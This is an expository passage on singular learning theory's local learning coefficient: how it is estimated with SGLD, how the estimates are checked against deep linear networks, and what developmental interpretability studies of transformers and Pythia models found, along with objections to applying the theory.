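### From WBIC to the local learning coefficient

So far λ has described a whole model, but training a neural network produces one setting of the weights, w*. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ(w*), is the volume exponent for parameters in a small ball around w*, where w* is a local minimum of the expected loss. The global λ is the lowest LLC among the best parameters. The theory assumes that the ball contains no equally good point that is more degenerate than w*, meaning one with a lower exponent, because such a point would determine the ball's exponent.

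Lau and colleagues obtain an estimator by making WBIC local. The free energy restricted to the ball is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. A local version of WBIC estimates this free energy, and Lₙ(w*) is just the training loss of the trained network, so it can be subtracted directly. Dividing what is left by log n gives

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E_local[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/log n

The estimator measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move around near w*. No second temperature is needed.

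The local average uses a posterior with a Gaussian pull towards w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The localization strength γ sets how hard the pull is. Its effect is easy to calculate for a single weight with loss Lₙ(w*) + c(w − w*)². The estimator returns

½ · 2cnβ/(2cnβ + γ)

This is close to the correct value of 1/2 if the loss is steep compared with γ. A completely flat direction correctly contributes zero. But a slightly curved direction contributes only part of the 1/2 it would contribute in the limit of infinite data. At finite n, the estimate therefore depends on how finely the posterior can resolve the loss.

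A Gaussian pull also differs from a ball with a hard edge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that using it recovers the true LLC for suitable γ, but they have not proved this.

In theory, the LLC does not change under smooth, invertible changes of the parameters, which is an advantage over measures based on curvature. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the curvature but not the function.

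The LLC still depends on the chosen model. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model equals the simple function, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it equals the lookup table. A solution with a low LLC therefore takes little precision to specify within the model, but it need not be simple in any other sense.

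### Sampling around a trained network

Ordinary MCMC would need the gradient over the whole training set at every step. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which makes do with a small random batch. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by

−(ε/2) [nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε

where Lₘ is the loss on a batch of m examples and ε is the step size. The first term moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back to w*, and the noise keeps them exploring. A step costs about as much as an ordinary training step, and the batch losses computed along the way double as the losses to average.

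The user has several settings to choose:

- **Step size.** Lau and colleagues found this to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. They suggest computing the probability that a standard MCMC correction would accept each step, and aiming for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. (A lower value calls for smaller steps. The paper's text has this the wrong way round.)
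- **Chain length.** The loss rises from its value at w* and then levels off. Only draws after that point should count, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.
- **Localization.** With a weak pull, the chain can wander off to weights with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. With a strong one, the pull swamps the gradient of the loss.
- **Temperature.** Many users depart from β = 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that SGLD behaves better at other values.

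The last departure can be large. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30 with γ = 0.01, eight chains of 4,000 steps and a burn-in of 2,500. The 1/log n rule would give nβ = 30 for a dataset of about 150 examples, but each of the paper's batches contained 1,024. The average rise in loss during sampling is λ̂/30, so the estimate describes the loss landscape at a much coarser tolerance than in the theory's limit. Such estimates are not estimates of λ(w*) in the theorem's sense, but they may still be useful for comparing networks sampled with the same settings.

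### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test. They multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so they can compute only linear functions, but their loss landscapes are highly degenerate. Miki Aoyagi derived their exact global λ.

Lau and colleagues generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters, with between 54 and 100 networks in each. Networks in the largest class had up to 40 hidden layers and 3,000 units per layer. Each network had 100,000 or 1,000,000 synthetic data points, and each chain ran for 10,000 or 50,000 steps, with only the last tenth used for the estimate. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across the whole range, both at the true weights and at weights found by training. The paper plots the errors but gives no summary number. Some chains diverged and are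 missing from the results.

This test is somewhat indirect because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best parameters, which is only a lower bound for the LLC at a randomly chosen one.

For the largest networks, the length of the chains kept them local in flat directions much more than the Gaussian pull did. With ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, the noise would move a weight in a flat direction by about 0.03 over 50,000 steps, while the pull, with γ = 1, would allow a spread of about 1.

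Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed the first problem by constructing deep linear networks at two kinds of optimal point and computing the exact LLC at each. "Special" points have the lowest possible LLC, and "generic" points are usually less degenerate. They used networks with up to about 100 million parameters for special points, but could feasibly compute the LLC at generic points only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

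They compared five samplers. Each could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but many of plain SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where it did so. The best results came from two samplers, based on the standard training methods RMSProp and Adam, that adapt the step size for each weight. These were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly by LLC, which matters most when researchers track changes during training.

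Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic points but consistently underestimated the LLC at special ones, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic points. This is a problem for studies of training, because a change in degeneracy could alter the sampler's bias as well as the true LLC.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates far exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum, or the calculation fails. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. On a four-layer attention-only transformer, where the true LLC is unknown, the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not.

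No theorem yet explains why any of these samplers work on such landscapes. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the optimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption whenever N is more than one. Related results show that the full-gradient version of the algorithm can diverge when the gradient grows this fast. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard what region a chain effectively explores as a central open question.

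### Theoretical bounds for nonlinear networks

Deep linear networks may not have the same kinds of degeneracy as nonlinear ones, so exact values or bounds for other networks would make better checks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function. The bounds apply at certain singular points that an earlier formula did not cover.

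Kurumadani describes the upper bound on λ as a shopping problem. For the tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units, learning the zero function, the budget is H, one for each input weight. There is one item at each of the prices 1, 3, 5 and so on, which are the powers in the Taylor series of tanh. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and can buy a fraction of the last one. The number of items bought is an upper bound on 2λ. With a budget of 100, the shopper buys exactly ten items, since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so λ is at most 5, which equals the exact value quoted earlier for a hundred hidden units.

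The bound matches known values whenever there is one input. With two or more inputs it can be too high, as in some cases of reduced rank regression. An estimate well above the bound suggests a sampling problem, but an estimate below it could still be wrong. The bound also assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, and calculating it requires knowing how many hidden units that takes. So it can be used to check a sampler on synthetic data, but not on a network trained on real text or images.

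## What the local learning coefficient shows about networks in training

Developmental interpretability uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Much of the work comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organization. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, describe the programme's aim as understanding models "through their evolution across the learning process". *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) compares the approach to studying embryos. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs.

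The safety motive for this research is that behavioural tests can miss differences in mechanism. As Wang and Murfet (2026) write in *Patterning*, "models with identical performance on evaluations may generalize differently out of distribution". A network's mechanism can also change while its loss barely changes, so researchers want a measurement that would detect such a change.

### Why solutions might change in stages

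The posterior puts the most probability on the region with the lowest local free energy, which is roughly nLₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only like log n, so the most probable region can change as data accumulate.

Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10, and solution B has an LLC of 50 but a loss lower by 0.01 per data point. With 10,000 data points, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 100 relative to A's, but its extra complexity raises it by 40 × log 10,000, or about 368, so the posterior favors A. With 100,000 data points, the fit lowers it by 1,000 and the complexity raises it by about 461, so the posterior favors B. The switch comes near n = 43,000, and it is abrupt because the difference in free energy is the log of the posterior odds between the regions around A and B.

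*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of message length. A complex set of weights takes more bits to specify at the start but slightly shortens the encoding of every later data point, so it makes the total message shorter only when there is enough data.

All of this concerns Bayesian inference with a growing dataset. In an ordinary training run, the number of gradient steps grows instead, and whether the same pattern appears there is an empirical question.

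### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. The only layers between its input and output layers were two layers of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

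The other network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The rule changed with every input, so the network had to infer it from the pairs. This is in-context learning, where a network improves at a task by using its input, without changing its weights.

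Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off or turned, and then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure.

| Network | Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Pairs of adjacent tokens |
| Language | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Longer common sequences |
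| Language | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| Language | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Converges |
| Regression | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| Regression | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Starts to specialize to the training distribution |
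| Regression | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Specializes further |
| Regression | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | – |

(Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps to predict "cat" after the next "the". They rely on the previous-token heads that form just before them.)

The regression network provides the clearest example of a change that barely shows in the loss curve. Over its third and fourth stages, the loss fell by only 0.12, about 5% of its earlier fall, while the LLC estimate fell by about a third of its earlier rise. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* also reports an LLC that falls as attention heads specialize, so a lower LLC does not mean that a network has less structure.

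But these falls do not follow from the free-energy argument. In the two-term formula, more data can only switch the posterior to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. The LLC may fall late in training because gradient descent reaches a complicated solution first and then slowly simplifies it. Hoogland and colleagues call the link to Bayesian inference an analogy.

A second method, which does not use the LLC, supports some of the boundaries. The study's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), tracked the networks' outputs on a fixed set of inputs and found distinctive bends in the path of the outputs near two of the language model's four boundaries and three of the regression network's four. Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. In the regression network, standard measures of curvature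 did not show the boundaries clearly.

The evidence that degeneracy drives development is only correlational. The stages cover all of training, so every new behaviour must fall in one of them. A match between a behaviour and a stage is therefore informative only if the behaviour starts or finishes forming near a stage boundary. Hoogland and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive.

### Measuring single attention heads

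An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined two refinements and applied them to the same 3-million-parameter architecture. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component's weights vary and holds the rest fixed. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code, to measure how much that dataset constrains the weights.

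The weight-refined curves of the 16 heads started out similar and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves by shape with a standard algorithm, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had classified separately based on the heads' behaviour. Induction heads and heads that match brackets ended with low values. In the second layer, the heads with higher values had memorized more "multigrams", common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a solution, since a simple rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. The multigram category is loose, though, because it includes every head that was not a previous-token, current-token or induction head.

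The network's two induction heads had almost the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher data-refined LLC on code. This suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and looked at where the predictions got worse. The examples that depended most on the head with the higher value contained more punctuation and special characters.

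They also used text probabilities from a one-layer transformer as the dataset, to measure how much each head encoded about the simple multigrams that such a network can predict. This measure tracked the ordinary one early in training, then fell below it from about the third stage. The drop was unexpectedly large for multigram heads in the first layer, which led Wang and colleagues to find evidence of a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers together predict more complex multigrams.

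These results require only that the estimates be ranked correctly, and Wang and colleagues say they have reason to believe only the ranking. The estimator assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the expected loss, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in the middle of training.

### Compressibility in models up to 6.9 billion parameters

No exact LLC is available for a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent quantity that should change with it, and chose how coarsely the weights can be stored. If many nearby weight settings work equally well, coarse storage should do little harm. They proved a version of this for data from a distribution that the model can represent, showing that there is a code that sends the model and then the data with a total length that exceeds the ideal by λ log n to leading order. They also argued less formally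 that, when the weights are rounded, each of the d weights needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits to keep the rise in loss below ε.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they quantized the weights, rounding each to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Over much of training, this minimum rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with R² of about 0.98.

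The fit looks impressive, but several things weaken it:

- Both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. Two steadily rising series will often fit a straight line well even if neither depends on the other.
- The linear fits leave out some of the checkpoints.
- The formula predicts a straight line in bits, but the results describe one in the number of values, which doubles with each extra bit. Over a narrow range the two are hard to tell apart.
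- The LLC estimates are only in the hundreds. Taken literally, the formula would then allow far less than a millionth of a bit per weight for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The experiment can therefore support the direction of the relation but not its size.

Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced the weight matrices with smaller approximations, compressibility mostly fell as the LLC rose, but for the largest model compressibility levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

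### Choosing data to steer what a network learns

Interventions are stronger evidence than correlations. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities, which measure how an average over the posterior would change if a particular example became slightly more common in the data. They then reversed the calculation to find what change in the data should produce a desired change inside the network.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied the weight of these tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier, and the models at 4 often had three induction heads, while the unmodified ones typically had one. The experiment is useful because it shows that the susceptibilities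 picked out the right tokens. The failure to learn repeated sequences at 0 is expected, since those sequences no longer count towards the loss.

The second experiment tests the LLC more directly. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly formed. Two rules fit all the training data. The correct rule checks the nesting, while a cruder one only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training set excluded strings such as ")(", on which the rules disagree, so accuracy on these strings shows which rule a network has learned. Networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310 on these strings, and most had learned the counting rule.

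Both rules reach zero training loss, so in theory the posterior should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet added correctly nested strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end. As predicted, this raised the LLC of networks that used the nesting rule and hardly changed it for those that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.004.

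The opposite intervention also shifted the outcome in the intended direction, raising the average accuracy to 0.497. The added strings lowered the LLC of both rules, with a larger drop for nesting, although Wang and Murfet had meant them to raise the LLC of the counting rule. The relative LLC therefore predicted the outcome for both interventions, while the susceptibilities correctly predicted the change in LLC for only one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

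### A test against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun made the most demanding comparison so far between this geometry and a network's mechanism. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, predicts the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. With four types of bracket, the final model predicts the correct one 59.5% of the time. When it is wrong, it usually predicts an opening bracket, which is often a legal continuation too.

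They first identified the circuit by disabling or altering parts of the network, without using geometry. They assigned roles to 26 of the network's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 larger processing blocks called MLPs). For example, erasing the directions in which these components record the currently open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random directions made almost no difference.

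Then they measured the geometry of all 144 components at all 154 published checkpoints. They defined the loss of an altered network as the divergence of its predictions from those of the unaltered checkpoint. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which removes one of the problems that Wang and colleagues had noted. When the loss is close to quadratic, the LLC estimate for a component is

½ Σᵢ τμᵢ/(τμᵢ + γ)

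where the μᵢ are the curvatures in different directions, τ plays the role of nβ, and γ is the localization strength. (The formula for a single weight in the previous section is one term of this sum.) When τ is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is called the Fisher trace. When τ is large, each steep direction contributes about ½, so the estimate counts directions.

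Ji and colleagues compared how these quantities and each component's causal effect changed between neighbouring checkpoints. They measured the causal effect by setting the component's output to zero, and used rank correlations that control for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. As a control, they replaced each component's own causal effect with the median over all components.

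| Measure | Median correlation with the component's own causal effect | With the median causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of steep directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation of 0.51 for the Fisher trace was positive for 97% of components, and it persisted on a second set of inputs. But the control correlation was almost as high, so most of the relation is a trend shared by the whole model. The Fisher trace can show that the network is changing, but it is little help in identifying which component is responsible. The correlation between the levels of the two quantities, rather than their changes, was only 0.15.

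The count is more specific to each component, but it worked poorly inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. Its correlation was 0.09 for the 26 components inside and 0.47 for the 118 outside. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that are already steep, which does not add to the count. The near-perfect result in the last row is less informative than it looks, because scaling a component's output slightly is already a mild version of disabling it.

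At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, on which Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. The same estimates had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so at these settings they provided almost no information beyond ordinary curvature.

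Ji and colleagues also checked how far the usual sampler, SGLD, moves the weights. They ran it with the standard software's settings, including γ = 100, on five components and on the full model at four checkpoints. Every chain ended outside the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. At the smaller of two step sizes, the typical weight had moved by about three times its usual magnitude, and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative. Limiting the movement to a twentieth of a weight's magnitude would require a γ of about 700,000, and a pull that strong towards the starting point would far outweigh the loss.

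This doesn't directly refute the compressibility results, because Urdshals and colleagues used a different temperature and a sampler that adapts its step sizes. But their pull toward the trained weights, γ = 300, was more than 2,000 times weaker than the one Ji and colleagues found necessary, so it is doubtful that their estimates describe the immediate neighbourhood of those weights. The estimates may still carry information. In the bracket task, estimates from chains that had moved far from the trained weights followed the growth of one internal feature over training, with a correlation of 0.46, but not its changes from one checkpoint to the next.

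### Objections to applying the theory

**Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling.** The free-energy argument concerns a posterior, while training follows a single path through the weights. Wang and Murfet say that the match between the two is a hypothesis, supported by some theory and experiments. Their parentheses experiment is the best evidence for it here, because the results of ordinary training matched a prediction from a Bayesian argument. The claim that training tends toward a low LLC depends on this hypothesis, but measuring the LLC does not, because the LLC is a property of the loss around a given set of weights, however training reached them.

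**The theorems hold in a limit that real networks may never approach.** In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the count of steep directions kept growing as they raised τ, without settling at a value that could be called λ. It grew by a factor of about four for each tenfold increase in τ, and faster at the highest values. Urdshals and colleagues address this kind of concern by comparing checkpoints of a single model under fixed settings, assuming that the choice of temperature does not distort the comparison. That is reasonable for tracking changes, but it means the number itself can no longer be interpreted as the theorem describes.

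The theory also assumes independent data. Urdshals and colleagues treat each full input window of text as one data point. This suits pretraining but does not account for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

**A low λ does not explain why a solution generalizes.** Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2023 essay, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. A preference for solutions that are simple for a given architecture helps only if the truth is also simple for that architecture, and the theory does not explain why this would be true for neural networks. The lookup table in the previous section has a lower LLC than the simple function, so the function with the lower LLC is not always the simpler one.

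λ/n gives the average error of Bayesian prediction on new data from the same distribution. But this takes λ as given and does not cover data from a different distribution. In the parentheses task, both rules were perfect on the training distribution, but most networks learned the one that failed outside it. Wang and Murfet's approach to this problem is to change the data until the desired rule has the relative advantage.

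None of these studies uses WAIC, although WAIC directly estimates loss on new data. One could compute the functional variance from the samples used to estimate the LLC, but the theorems that justify WAIC would not apply to a tempered, localized posterior.
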